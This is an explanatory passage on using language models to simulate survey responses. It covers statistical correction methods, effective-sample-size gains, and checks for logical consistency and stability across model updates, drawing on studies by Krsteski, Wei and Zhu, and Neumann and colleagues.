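| Simulation method | Error, uncorrected | Error, λ = 1 | Error, best λ | Gain, λ = 1 | Gain, best λ |
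|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 56% | 11% | 4.3% | −32% | 4.0% |
| Personas from past answers | 51% | 9% | 5.4% | −36% | 6.9% |
| Training on earlier answers from the same survey | 35% | 7% | 2.8% | −37% | 1.7% |
| Training on SubPOP | 86% | 19% | 3.5% | −43% | 1.3% |

With full weight, every simulation reduced precision. With the best weight, a simulation improved precision by as much as adding one to seven respondents to the 100. Krsteski and colleagues also found that a pollster on a fixed budget should use most of the human answers for correction and few or none for fine-tuning.

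Wei and Zhu applied the method to 83 questions from two large American surveys, one of opinions and one of health. Conventional statistical models, which can learn from earlier rounds of a survey, increased the effective sample size by about 7–12% for estimates of averages. Language models increased it less, but they can make predictions for a question with no earlier rounds. Gains were generally smaller for opinions than for health, and smaller for regression coefficients than for averages.

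The correction works on new questions because it doesn't depend on whether the model has seen them, but it always needs human answers, and for a small group those answers must come from that group. Krsteski and colleagues report that 100 responses were enough to correct estimates for subpopulations too, but a 12% gain would only make the 25 or so rural women over 65 in an ordinary poll as informative as 28. The human sample also has to represent the population. If conservatives who distrust pollsters refuse to take part, the corrected estimate will have the same bias as the sample.

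It also corrects only one quantity at a time. A pollster can correct the shares for Democrats and Republicans separately and subtract them to get the partisan gap, but the individual simulated answers remain as stereotyped as before. *QuEst* (2025) extends the approach from averages to quantile-based measures, and uses Llama 3.1 70B and an OpinionQA question on same-sex marriage to estimate the views of the middle half of the population.

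### Checks before relying on a simulation

Some faults can be detected without a large human survey. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) had nine models use a six-point scale to rate how harmful various claims were to particular groups. The models answered as men, as women and as an average person. Some claims were about divisive topics such as abortion, and others were harmless, such as "A circle is round."

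Neumann and colleagues' check for logical consistency uses the fact that a population's average must lie between the averages of its parts. If simulated men average 2 and simulated women 4, an overall average of 5 is impossible. The overall average could plausibly lie between the two groups' averages on at least 80% of the claims in only 12 of the 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt they tested. Nineteen combinations passed a stricter version, which requires one fixed mix of men and women to explain all the averages in a topic.

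Some failures of the simpler version may be less serious than they sound. If a model gives men 3.0 and women 3.1, a little random variation can put the average outside that range. Several of the models understated the differences between men and women on divisive topics, which would make such failures more likely.

The 2025 version of *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* includes a check for stability across model updates. Simulated men's ratings of claims about Black Americans changed by about two points between the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. A pollster tracking opinion with the model over those months would have reported a large change in men's views that came entirely from the software. The paper also cites earlier work in which two versions of GPT-3.5 gave different answers to 27% of OpinionQA questions.

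The last check compares the simulation with prior knowledge or a small human sample. For example, men and women should agree about circles and differ about abortion, but none of the nine models met both expectations. Compared with about 1,600 human ratings, GPT-3.5 tended to exaggerate differences between men and women on less divisive topics. Newer models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, understated these differences on divisive topics.

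No model passed every check, nor did any method that Neumann and colleagues tried on GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning on human ratings of 40 claims produced full agreement with expectations and human data on the other 120, but lowered the score on the simpler consistency test from 44% to 19%. Putting the most similar human-rated claims in the prompt raised that score to 88%, but the model failed the stricter test on every topic. Models newer than GPT-5 mini may do better, and a pollster can run the consistency and stability checks on them without human answers.
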